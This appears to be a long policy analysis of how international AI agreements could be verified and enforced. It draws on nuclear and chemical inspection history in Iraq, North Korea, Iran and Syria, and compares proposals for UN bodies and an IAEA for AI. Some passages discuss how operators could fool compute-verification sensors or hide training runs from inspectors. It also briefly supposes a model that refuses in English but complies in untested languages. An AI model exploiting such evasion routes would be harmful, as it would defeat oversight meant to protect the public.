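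Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have accepted full inspections, and there would have been no war, if transparency had not conflicted with security. That is probably too strong, because Washington also wanted to remove Saddam for other reasons, and Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors in the early 1990s. But the conflict clearly damaged trust. Inspectors lost access for almost four years, and governments that dislike inspections gained an argument against them. Iran, for example, has made similar charges against the IAEA.

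The commission also had far more power than an AI body could expect, because the Security Council imposed it on a country that had just lost a war. China and the United States would have to agree to inspections, and what happened in Iraq may make them reluctant.

### Inspecting without seeing everything

One answer is to use inspectors whom both sides trust. Coe and Vaynman accept that a neutral body could in principle report whether a state was complying and nothing else, but a state may still fear that the body is biased or that a rival's spies have infiltrated it. Rivals can also inspect each other, as Argentina and Brazil do, or pair their national inspectors, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes. These arrangements help little if the inspectors have to see the most valuable secrets.

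Managed access limits what inspectors see. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and switch off computers, as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' concerns. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and check power meters with every screen switched off. Managed access works well for counting chips but less well for finding out what they are running, because that is often what the host wants to keep secret.

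An information barrier can help protect secrets during an inspection by examining a secret object and showing the inspector only the result. In the 1980s the United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there. Coe and Vaynman consider the new inspection arrangements one reason the superpowers could agree in 1987 to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Another reason was that Soviet leaders had decided their military was exaggerating the danger of inspections.

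A similar barrier for AI might be a small computer cluster that both sides had examined and locked. The developer would load its encrypted training records, and the cluster would re-run the parts of the training that inspectors had chosen and report only "match" or "mismatch". However, both governments would have to trust the cluster. The host would worry that it leaked secrets, while the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it to report a match.

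Building such a device together also takes trust. According to Hatz, Ding (2024) studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety and found that sharing the more complex safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that passes between a cluster and the outside world, at the data centre's internet connection, to reduce the need for equipment that both sides trust. Each fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, which can later show whether someone has changed the record. The method would give inspectors evidence of what a cluster had done, but they would still need other methods to judge whether the work was allowed.

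*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) looks at a different signal, the electric current that a chip draws. Its measurements come from an Nvidia H200 and include training hidden inside what the operator had declared as ordinary service to users. A sensor that measures current would not need to read the model or its data. But a frontier data centre has tens of thousands of chips and an operator who may be trying to fool the sensor, so a test on one kind of chip is only a first step.

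### How ready the methods are

Researchers who work on these methods are fairly open about how much remains to be done.

| Method | Readiness, according to its source | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Ready now, but labour-intensive and not continuous | Ansari |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff | Need little preparation; how well they would work is unclear | Baker and colleagues |
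| Checking a chip's location by software | Needs engineering but no basic research | Ansari |
| Network taps and sensors outside the chip | Cheats could probably get round them until there is substantial progress | Baker and colleagues |
| Meters built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 more years to spread widely | Ansari |
| Chips that start a large training run only if several governments approve | Speculative, with no prototype | Ansari |

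Baker and colleagues hope to combine six largely independent layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, the three that rely on people would together catch 87.5 per cent of violations, and a fourth would raise this to about 94 per cent. In the worked example above, three layers would be enough if inspections exposed no secrets, but a state that expected to lose secrets worth 6 would need the fourth.

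The 50 per cent figure is invented, and the layers may not be as independent as the calculation assumes. A small team of loyal staff could defeat the whistleblower programme and the interviews. These methods would probably also work better in the United States than in China, where the state has more control over what people say. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States, the more open side in the Cold War, pushed for inspections partly for this reason.

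The apparent agreement among researchers is weaker evidence than it looks. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) say that credible ways to pause AI development already exist, though they admit that some are not ready for use. One of these researchers works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, and they took most of their eleven methods from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Ansari's review relies partly on Al Ramiah and colleagues. None of these works reports a trial in which a determined government tried to cheat.

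Ansari's figures add up to five and a half to eight years before meters built into chips become common. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to require a meter in every chip. Scher and Thiergart think that states need not wait, because physical access to data centres can often replace missing technology. They may be right about detection, but foreign inspectors would then be entering before anyone had built a reliable information barrier, when the inspected state's secrets would be least protected.

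## What happens after a violation is found

If inspectors caught a government or company training a forbidden AI system, somebody would still have to stop it. Nuclear safeguards have a written procedure for responding to violations, and states have used it often enough to show where it tends to fail.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 members decide whether the state has broken its safeguards agreement. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to the UN. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take these steps one at a time or all at once. The Board decides by majority, and no member has a veto.

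The Security Council comes last. It can demand compliance, impose sanctions or authorise force, unless a permanent member objects.

| Stage | North Korea, from 1992 | Iran, from 2002 | Iran, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious doubts to a finding by the Board | Under a year | 37 months | About six years |
| Finding to a report to the Council | Same day | Over four months | 15 months |
| Report to the Council's first resolution | 40 days | Nearly six months | None by the Council's meeting in October 2026 |
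| Report to UN sanctions | 13 and a half years | Ten and a half months | Earlier sanctions had already returned |

The Statute requires the Board to report a breach but sets no deadline. After finding Iran in breach in June 2025, the Board put off its report at meeting after meeting to give Tehran time to change course, according to a joint statement in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Such a delay would be risky with AI because, at the rates given earlier, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would double between two and almost four times in 15 months.

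### North Korea

In 1992 North Korea let in inspectors, whose samples suggested it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April. On 11 May the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, to ask North Korea to comply, but attached no penalty. According to a United Nations account, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal a month later, one day before it was due to take effect.

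The United States and North Korea then made a deal, the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but the agency reported years later that it still could not verify North Korea's original declaration.

The bargain collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. Members may leave on three months' notice, but North Korea claimed it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. An IAEA spokesman said the full three months still applied, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology*. In its withdrawal statement, which Atomic Archive reproduces, North Korea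 called the IAEA "a servant and a spokesman for the US".

The Board reported the case again in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. North Korea tested again in 2009. The International Peace Institute (2010) reviewed the case and listed the treaty's withdrawal rules among the problems members needed to address. A state can learn a good deal about nuclear technology as a member, then withdraw and keep that knowledge.

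By 2017 North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests, and China had voted for sanctions that banned most of North Korea's exports and capped its oil imports. The Security Council could therefore impose severe measures once the great powers agreed, but North Korea kept its bombs. Russia and China vetoed further sanctions in 2022, and in 2024 Russia shut down the UN panel that monitored the existing ones. A group of states has since replaced the panel with its own team.

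### Iran

The IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 mostly concerned old activities. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which the agency linked to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. In its resolution, the Board complained that Iran had cleaned up sites and given explanations that were not technically credible. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

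Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how to resume inspections, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. When the Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium in November, Iran cancelled the agreement, as Davenport (2025) reports in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more attacks on nuclear sites.

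UN sanctions on Iran had meanwhile returned through a "snapback" procedure in the Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. Any participant in the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not stop Britain, France and Germany from using the procedure in August 2025. Russia and China refuse to recognise the result, and in September 2026 they were still preventing the committee that oversees the sanctions from working, according to Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Iran maintains that the resolution, and everything under it, expired in October 2025 (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

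The Board finally reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China voted against the report. In 2006 the same two governments allowed sanctions on Iran. The rules were the same then, but relations between the permanent members were much better.

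In November 2026 inspectors could visit only the power station at Bushehr. Before the first attacks Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency has estimated could be enough for around ten bombs, according to Perfil's *Rafael Grossi advirtió que el OIEA lleva más de un año* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, said he could not tell where the uranium was or what had happened to it. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published the agency's November report, points out that the agency's inability to account for the uranium does not prove Iran has diverted it to weapons.

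Iran's nuclear chief says the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the attacks on Iran (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that inspections can fully resume only after attacks and threats end (Al-Manar, *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, 2026).

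Iran also accuses Grossi of passing sensitive information about its facilities to the United States and Israel, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (2026), a newsletter article. This is unproven, and the date of the Board's finding is weak evidence of collusion, because the finding drew on years of reports and Israel almost certainly did not plan its attack overnight. Even so, other governments may conclude that a critical report can help their enemies justify an attack.

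An Iranian deputy foreign minister said the agency probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to judge how well American weapons had worked, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Even if the inspectors were honest, an accurate account of what survived would be useful to anyone planning another strike. Grossi was also a candidate for UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto an appointment to that post. This gave him a reason to avoid offending Moscow and Beijing as well as Washington, but it didn't make him look more independent to anyone else.

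### Syria

Inspectors confirmed violations in Syria, but the UN Security Council did not punish the government. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The Council promised to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments. The OPCW oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but its investigators then confirmed further attacks with chlorine and sarin.

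In 2016 a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN blamed Syrian government forces for several chlorine attacks. A draft Security Council resolution imposing sanctions won nine votes in February 2017, enough to pass, but Russia and China vetoed it. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase that April after another sarin attack, and struck again with Britain and France a year later, both times without the Council's approval.

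In 2020, OPCW investigators first blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks carried out in 2017. Members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in April 2021, four years after the attacks. This was the heaviest penalty they had used. Better inspections would not have changed much, because the investigators had already established who was responsible.

### When the violator has a veto

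Under an AI agreement, a permanent member of the UN Security Council might use its veto to protect itself, rather than an ally as Russia did over Syria. The United States and China are the states best able to break a rule on advanced AI, and either could veto any punishment by the Council. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force.

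The chance of a Council penalty is roughly the product of the chances at each stage:

chance of a penalty = d × b × s,

where d is the chance that inspectors detect the violation, b the chance that the board then confirms it, and s the chance that the Council acts. Suppose d is 0.8, b is 0.9 and s is 0.1. A violator then has a 7.2 per cent chance of a penalty. Perfect inspectors would raise this only to 9 per cent. If the violator has a veto and uses it, s is zero, and it no longer matters how good the inspectors are.

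An AI treaty could copy the snapback so that no state could veto penalties. But states would still have to enforce them, and Russia and China have shown with Iran how easily large states can refuse. Penalties against the United States or China would also hurt the countries that imposed them, many of which depend on American chips or Chinese goods.

Governments sometimes punish violators without the Security Council, as the American strikes on Syria and Iran show. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China and the United States could not bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so acting without the Council is weakest as a fallback in the same cases where a veto would block the Council.

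The procedure could still be useful against other countries. If a developer in a smaller state began a dangerous project and both Washington and Beijing wanted it stopped, the Council could act quickly and impose serious penalties. North Korea's neighbours and the great powers did this to North Korea for about a decade. But an AI regime that worked only against other countries would confirm the suspicion that the leading powers had written rules for everyone else.

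### Did nonproliferation work anyway?

Whatever the faults of its enforcement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty has a good record for an agreement with about 190 members. Nine states have nuclear weapons, while President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them during the 1970s. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb.

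The IAEA can refuse to vouch for a state, as it has with Iran, but it could not stop North Korea's nuclear work. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) overstates the agency's power by treating its inspections as a successful example of institutional veto power, meaning formal authority to stop a dangerous use of technology.

The agency's record at detection is mixed too. Its laboratory work exposed the gap in North Korea's declaration, but it missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991. American and British intelligence uncovered Libya's programme, which Libya gave up in 2003. An Iranian opposition group publicised Iran's hidden plants in 2002, and Israel found and bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 before the agency knew about it. Inspectors later did much of the work to establish what the sites were for.

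Much of the pressure to stop nuclear weapons work came from allies. In the 1970s the United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to abandon work that could have led to a bomb. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of American sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States, so the states that went ahead were mostly those with little to lose from sanctions. This would explain why sanctions seem to fail so often, since people count the few governments that defied them and overlook the larger number that never started a weapons programme.

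Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) finds that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after adjusting for the fact that states with little interest in them were more likely to join. The treaty's effect is still hard to separate from that of American pressure. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 while the United States was pressing it over a planned plant for extracting plutonium. Some governments also had their own reasons for giving up nuclear weapons, including South Africa's, which dismantled six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991.

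The agency probably supplied facts and reassurance, while powerful states supplied most of the penalties. A country that can see its neighbour's reactors are peaceful has less reason to start a weapons programme. In 2006 the Board's findings also gave Russia and China grounds to support sanctions on Iran, which an American accusation alone might not have done. Independent findings about AI could help in the same ways. But the alliance pressure that restrained South Korea and Taiwan would do little to restrain the United States or China, since neither relies on a stronger protector.

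Whether a similar record would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm a failure would do. North Korea's bombs are dangerous, but other states have so far deterred it from using them. Scher and colleagues fear a superintelligence that nobody could deter. If ten developers each had a 1 per cent chance a year of getting round a ban, the chance that at least one would succeed within ten years would be 63 per cent. Even at 0.1 per cent a year each, it would be nearly 10 per cent, which is far too high if one success would be fatal.

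For damage that societies can recover from, such as most cyberattacks, cutting the number of dangerous projects from twenty to three would be a large gain. Delay may help whether or not societies can recover from the damage. The Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium plants for eight years, and eight more years of safety research could matter a great deal for AI.

People who believe that a single failure would be fatal have the strongest reason to want force used early, before a board votes or a council meets. Iran is a discouraging precedent for this too, because inspectors have lost track of 440 kg of uranium after two rounds of attacks. An attack on a data centre could likewise miss hidden copies of the model.

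## Representation and the case for a body open to all states

Most countries have neither a frontier AI company nor a veto in the Security Council. If the leading powers wrote the rules for AI and enforced them on everyone else, these countries would have no say in the rules but would have to live with them, and with any disaster the rules failed to prevent. Defenders of universal bodies think this would be unfair and would also work badly. The second objection matters more to anyone who mainly wants advanced AI under control.

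### Taking part and getting results

Political scientists often divide legitimacy into two kinds, following Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999). A body has input legitimacy if those affected by its decisions help make them. It has output legitimacy if its decisions solve problems that people care about.

The Financial Action Task Force has some output legitimacy but little input legitimacy. It has about 40 members, yet more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its rules against money laundering. The task force may publicly list a country that falls short, which makes foreign banks wary of that country, even if it had no vote on the rules or the list. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI has the opposite weakness, because every state can take part but the Dialogue cannot decide anything.

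A universal body can claim to represent nearly all governments, but representing people through their governments is also an imperfect kind of democracy. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion, and many of the governments that vote there never won a free election. The G7's members are all democracies, but they have only about a tenth of the world's population.

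### Who takes part now

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The body called for universal, networked governance in its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). It also checked which countries belonged to seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and the declaration from the first AI summit. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118, or 61 per cent of the UN's members, belonged to none, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*.

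The figure of seven is less striking than it looks because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven members could belong to all of them. The figure of 118 is more informative, but the count excluded UN texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which almost every state had adopted. Rapporteurs of the advisory body therefore overstated it when they wrote in Philstar (2024) that those countries were party to no AI governance framework at all.

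All UN members have since gained access to the Global Dialogue. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* reports Guterres as saying that 111 of the countries at its first meeting, in July 2026, had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Many of them were probably among the 118, though attending a discussion is a much smaller step than signing up to a set of principles.

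Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that holding the meetings in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers for some participants. When the Security Council discussed frontier AI in September 2026, the only speakers from the Global South were representatives of member states, as a former OECD official complains in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. The invited speakers were technology executives and Yoshua Bengio, but not the journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with him.

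Survey evidence on whom people trust to regulate AI mostly concerns governments. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53 per cent trusted the EU, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. These results suggest that a body run jointly by the United States and China would struggle to win public trust, although people might trust the two together more than either alone. The comparison did not include the UN. All 25 countries belonged to at least one of the seven initiatives, so the results give no direct evidence of what people in the 118 excluded countries want.

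### Why include everyone?

AI can harm people in countries that build none of it. At the November summit in Barbados, a questioner asked the prime minister, Mia Mottley, whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have an off switch for the company's models. She answered yes to both, and said the switch should be a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse its terms and stop selling there. Refusing would be much harder if every country demanded the same terms.

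Small countries also depend on decisions made by large ones. In 2026 the US Commerce Department let roughly a hundred American institutions use Anthropic's most capable model, two weeks after export controls had taken it offline for everyone. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, objects that the approved users were American even though people everywhere are affected. He asks why Britain and the United States can have frontier models tested before release when the other 191 states cannot. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the choice many countries face between proprietary American systems and Chinese ones whose weights anyone can download.

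Countries that rely on British or American test results may miss local problems. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel, said at the Barbados summit that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but fulfil it in a language that nobody tested. According to a United Nations transcript, Guterres argued at the first Global Dialogue that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems and assign responsibility.

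A second argument is that states will evade rules they had no part in making. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty also creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and states may have good reason to withhold consent. Suppose that hosting a forbidden project would earn a state $1 billion and cause expected harm of $50 billion, spread evenly over the world's population. A state with 0.1 per cent of that population would bear $50 million of the harm, one-twentieth of what it earned.

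A vote in a universal body would not change that sum. To refuse the project, the state would need to receive something worth more than $950 million, such as access to advanced AI, or expect a penalty of that size. Defenders of universal bodies therefore usually combine membership with a bargain, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does when it promises help with civilian nuclear energy. Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion. That is nearly as much as the UN's regular budget for 2026, and the summit's hosts named no donors.

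The evasion argument is weaker for the largest training runs than for finished models. Most small states could not host a frontier project, because they lack chips and electricity. But anyone can copy a model whose weights are public and misuse it almost anywhere, so rules on using finished models need enforcement by many more governments.

Excluded states can also challenge the rules in another forum. Many countries negotiated a 15 per cent minimum tax on large companies through the OECD, but developing countries have since pursued a tax convention at the UN. Oweke describes this as an attempt to correct an unfair division of taxing rights under the OECD's rules, and thinks the same desire for a forum open to everyone led many countries to support the UN's AI bodies. Broader participation would not have been enough to save the OECD deal, however, because the United States withdrew from it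 in January 2025.

The third argument is that countries could gather evidence about AI faster by pooling reports of accidents. Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* reports that the UN's scientific panel describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have it. If a hospital in Nairobi discovered that a model gave dangerous advice in Swahili, hospitals in Tanzania would want to know the same week. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, Xinhua reported.

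Governments can commission good science without every country taking part, as 28 did at the 2023 summit with the expert report that Bengio led. A universal forum mainly makes it harder for governments to dismiss the findings as somebody else's. It also gives poorer countries a way to ask for research on problems the leading companies have little reason to study.

### The defenders' own doubts

Two pieces from New York University's Center on International Cooperation in autumn 2026 give a fair idea of how much a universal forum can do. The centre has a programme called "Defending and Promoting Multilateralism", and *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had already devoted a chapter to why the UN must lead, so the centre is not predisposed against the UN.

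In the September piece, Joris de Mooij discusses the co-chairs' summary of the first Global Dialogue and credits the Dialogue with identifying areas of broad agreement. Child protection stood out among the recurring themes. But the Center on International Cooperation also warns that states may struggle to get beyond the lowest common denominator. Almost any government can support protecting children, so agreement on that is little evidence that the same governments could agree on when a company must stop training a model.

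In its October piece, the Center on International Cooperation said AI was everywhere at the General Assembly's high-level week, which suggests that governments want to discuss it. The piece also asked what the week had revealed about future cooperation beyond the speeches, which is harder to measure than how often AI came up.

The General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, told an audience in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible" and that countries could never build the UN again today, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. Her remarks make a decent case for keeping the UN's AI bodies despite their weakness, because if states abandoned them and later wanted a universal forum, they might be unable to agree on a new one.

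### Guterres's call for a framework

Arab News (2026) reported that Guterres, speaking in Barbados on 23 November 2026, called for a "principles-based" framework with "independent and credible oversight", to be developed within a year. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to carry out these measures. He also wanted countries to report serious incidents across borders.

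At the end of the summit, Guterres told reporters only that states should "begin discussions" on a framework, according to dpa-AFX. The weaker wording is probably more realistic. The second Global Dialogue meets on 3 and 4 May 2027, about five months after the call, and governments are not due to start reviewing the UN's AI mandate until October 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to push for a framework.

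WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that in his opening speech he urged countries to make their national approaches compatible, with comparable assessments and common terms, and said they did not need a single model. He did not propose a world regulator. This makes the proposal easier for Washington to accept, but it leaves "independent oversight" vague. An overseer that checked whether countries had testing laws would need far less power than one that tested the AI models itself.

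The response so far has been thin. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal without firm funding. Emmanuel Macron told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed France's Paris Call for AI Security. He said access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles, which would give them some force, but through countries with large markets rather than the UN. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, accepted that AI was sometimes moving faster than safety, but wanted AI to spread more quickly in the Global South.

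### An IAEA for AI

The more ambitious plan is a new agency with inspectors. Belfield (2024) gives one of the fuller accounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether companies and states met them, and help countries gain access to AI. He takes this combination from the IAEA, which both promotes and inspects nuclear energy, so his agency would not try to stop frontier development.

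Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages:

1. National AI safety institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and agree on methods.
3. Governments adopt common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. An international body checks whether companies follow them.
5. Inspectors begin trial visits to data centres.

The first two stages have partly happened. The third has stalled because the later summits shifted their focus towards investment. However, Oweke reports early signs that the 2027 summit in Switzerland will return to safety and security.

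To give states a reason to join, Belfield adds a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. This would help with the evasion problem, since a state that hosted a forbidden project would lose its supply. But only a few countries control that supply, so even a universal agency would rely on them for its main penalty.

One objection to the nuclear comparison is that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about AI. Belfield replies that the key states already agree to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that independent testing will supply evidence about the rest. More testing since then has not settled the matter. In September 2026 President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to an AP report in Boston 25 News'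 *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*. Governments agree more about misuse than about loss of control, so an agency might have to start with misuse. Dario Amodei told the Security Council something similar, suggesting narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Belfield also answers the objection that inspectors cannot inspect software, pointing out that although a trained model is intangible, training one takes enormous equipment. He estimated that, if trends continued, the largest training run in 2030 would use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's and draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies each, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. This answers the objection well for large training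 runs but does little about finished models. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far less computing.

The last objection is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful at building agreement on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring states, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it. Membership is weak evidence of success, since about as many states belong to the biological weapons treaty, which has no inspectors. His critics may also be judging the agency by how well it prevents the spread of nuclear weapons. It has been fairly good at checking declared material, but it could not stop North Korea from building a bomb and has lost track of Iran's enriched uranium.

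*The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (PassBlue, 2026), the original version of Accascina's essay, proposes starting with a small evaluation unit within the UN, using its existing computing centre. Companies would extend their existing voluntary testing agreements with the British and US governments to this unit. This would need no treaty, but the companies could refuse, and the US government might object if they agreed.

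### Using the agencies that already exist

Ryan Nabil of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, would rather not create an AI agency at all. He argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that autonomous weapons, face recognition and economic development raise different problems, so a single agency covering them all would be too broad to deal with any of them well. He wants each UN agency to handle AI within its own field. The ITU would do more on technical standards, for example, and UN working groups would help poorer countries assess risks.

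Nabil expects voluntary frameworks to succeed more often than binding ones, and frameworks on civilian subjects more often than those on military ones. He seems right about what states will accept. But voluntary advice from a dozen agencies would not stop a dangerous training run, and Nabil doesn't claim that it would. Writing around the end of 2023, he thought long-term risks were too uncertain to build an agency around, but accepted that some problems might eventually need new institutions, inside or outside the UN.

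Klein and Patrick also expect several institutions to share the work, but they would not keep it all within the UN. They call the result a regime complex, a set of overlapping arrangements in which no institution has authority over the others. Climate policy has one, made up of treaties, scientific bodies, funds, development banks and groups of cities. They think a regime complex lets governments work on several problems at once, choose different members for different tasks, and make progress without waiting for a treaty.

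The Carnegie Endowment authors acknowledge that with nobody in charge, institutions may duplicate some work and leave other work undone, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. States that dislike one body can also turn to another or set up a rival. They cite cyberspace as a warning of how badly discord among major powers can split the rules. Something similar may be happening with AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) discusses meetings that included the ITU's summit in Geneva and China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

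### What rival states would fear

Rival governments fear that others will cheat, that a rival will steer the body, and that whoever is behind will catch up. The table shows how each fear applies to the plans above.

| Plan | Cheating | Steering | Catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA for AI | Less to fear, if the leading states admit inspectors | More to fear, because the agency would see secrets and influence chip supplies | Shared technology would alarm the leader, and chip limits would alarm the follower |
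| Existing UN agencies | No change, since the rules are voluntary | Little to fear, though states still compete for posts | Little effect, because nobody accepts a limit |
| Overlapping institutions | Depends on whether some group agrees to inspections | States can avoid bodies they distrust | Depends on who joins and what they must give up |

Plans that ease states' fear of rivals steering the body mostly do so by giving it little power, and even then some fear remains. The ITU cannot make its technical standards compulsory, yet the American and Russian governments treated the 2022 campaign for its leadership as a contest over the future of the internet. The American candidate beat the Russian one by 139 votes to 25. Rivals would presumably fight harder over an agency whose inspectors entered data centres.

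China would be especially hard to persuade to accept Belfield's chip agreement, because it builds on American export controls that already restrict what China can buy. Chinese officials could easily see it as an attempt to make those controls permanent under the UN's name. They might see it differently if certification guaranteed China access to the chips, but then the United States would give up one of its main advantages.

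A body open to all states can still give some more voting power than others. Nearly every country belongs to the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on economic size. The United States holds a little over 16 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block those decisions alone. An AI agency could likewise let all states join, speak and receive its findings, while the United States and China each kept a blocking vote on inspections. This would address the US government's worry about hostile majorities, but it would deny smaller states the equality that many of them value in the UN. The agency would also be unable to act against either leading power.

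Guterres seems willing to let the countries with the most advanced AI go first. In September 2026 he said that they should make contact, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, and that a wider summit with "everybody on board" would make sense at the right moment. Without waiting for those talks or a summit, more than 20 countries, led by Finland and Norway, have proposed an international agency to oversee frontier AI.

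## What small groups of states have done in arms control

States have often formed small groups to control weapons when a universal body was unable to or did not exist. They have inspected each other, withheld exports, stopped ships and, most recently, taken over work that a veto had ended at the UN. Most of these groups dealt with things that officials can count or seize, such as missiles, uranium and machine tools, so their successes may not carry over to software.

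### Rivals who inspect each other

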